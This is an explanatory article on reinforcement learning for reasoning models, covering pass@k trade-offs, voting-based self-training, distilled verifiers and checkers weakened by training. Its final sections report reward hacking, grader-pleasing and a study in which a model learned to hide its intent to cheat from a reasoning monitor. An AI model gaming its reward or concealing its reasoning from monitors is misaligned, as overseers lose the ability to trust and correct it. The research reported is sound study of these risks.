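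Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 2%. After training, it solves the first on 90% and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for 25 school mathematics problems that a base model rarely solved and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' lead. They also found that distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve, because the teacher supplied methods the student lacked.

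Later work has narrowed the finding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a typical case: Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points at pass@1 but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64. On a 30-question test, that drop would be one problem. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) checked whether such reversals are larger than chance would produce. Of nine published models tested with ordinary length limits, only one showed such a reversal, narrowly, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. With a much longer limit and 1,060 new problems, the reversal was real for two models with 1.5 billion weights, but two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

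Where the loss was real, it came from 2–3% of the problems. The base model sometimes solved these, but the trained model gave the same wrong answer every time. One base model solved two competition problems on 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Even when shown the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the trained model usually still failed to solve such problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) similarly proves that, in a simplified model of training where different strategies suit different questions, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some question.

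The loss may also depend on how long developers train and on which questions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that over three quarters of one training run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If a model solves a question once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more practice on that question can't improve pass@256. When they trained only on questions with no successful attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method penalises failed attempts directly, so the model could still learn which answers to avoid.

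Help from a stronger model had a larger effect. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points lower.

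Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, directly measured what 20 released models had gained from outcome RL. When output length was tightly limited, most of the change came from whether models finished within the limit. When the limit was long enough, the trained models were right more often on the problems they finished. Problems that the base model had answered incorrectly in all eight finished attempts added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. All 20 models had started from models that already reasoned at length, so the study doesn't cover the training that first taught them to do so.

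This is good news for a company that wants one dependable answer and so needs to turn a 60% success rate into 95%. The loss at high k matters to someone running a huge search with a proof checker, where one success in 10,000 attempts is enough.

### Whether voting still helps after training

If training moves the benefit of voting into the weights, voting should add less afterwards. Wilson's team tested this on MATH-500. Training the model on its own votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, so the advantage of voting shrank by about 21 points. Training on true answers raised single-answer accuracy by 26.2 points and the vote's accuracy to 84.5%, so it improved the model in ways that training on its own votes did not.

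Voting still helped, at least early in training. After ten steps of training on votes, the model was right on 32.0% of single attempts at the hardest problems, compared with 54.1% for a vote among 64 attempts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposes that continuing to train on votes should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. Checking this condition requires some questions with known answers.

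Training on votes also makes agreement a worse sign of accuracy. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the share of samples that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were right before training, and 15 points higher after training on votes. After training on true answers, the gap stayed at 9 or 10 points. A system that abstains or calls a stronger model when samples disagree would therefore miss more errors after training on votes.

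### Distilling the verifiers

Developers can also train a wrapper's checker into a smaller model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a 400-million-weight version of Weaver, trained to predict the full set of verifiers' estimate of the probability that an answer is right, using only the question and answer. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and ran on one graphics processor. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in computation, but its own figures, a drop from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs for each set of 100 answers, give a reduction of 97%.

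Checking answers with the small verifier takes little compute, but the system still has to generate 100 answers to every question. In *Beyond Strict Verification*, Saad-Falcon and Juravsky tried to remove that computation too. They used the small verifier to pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and trained a Llama model with a billion weights to prefer the high-scoring answers. The attempt failed, and they found that the pairs were noisy but still contained some useful information. One student project with a very small model is weak evidence about whether the idea can work, but it shows that a verifier good enough to choose among answers may not be good enough to train on.

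### When training spoils the checker

Training a model against a checker makes the checker less useful as a test. The checker in the earlier examples, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, can raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 90%. Suppose training teaches the model to produce only answers like the accepted ones, so that it reaches 90% without the checker. The checker would then accept every remaining error, so running it again would remove none. A second checker that made independent mistakes and was not used in training could still raise accuracy to 99%.

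The result can be much worse if wrong answers that pass are easier to produce than right ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained on science questions with vote rewards. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but still gave 0 as its final answer. Every sample gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward.

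He and colleagues expect outside validators to avoid this decline, since a compiler or proof checker doesn't get weaker as the model improves. Their argument is right for a proof checker but less convincing for unit tests, because a model trained against an incomplete set of tests can learn to write programs that fail only on the untested inputs.

Training may also teach a model to please its grader, a tendency that Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests could miss this tendency, because a model that serves the grader looks just like one that serves the user whenever both favor the same behavior. A test has to distinguish the two kinds of model, for example by teaching a model that its grader favors one behavior and its users another, and then observing which it follows.

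Training can also make a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.
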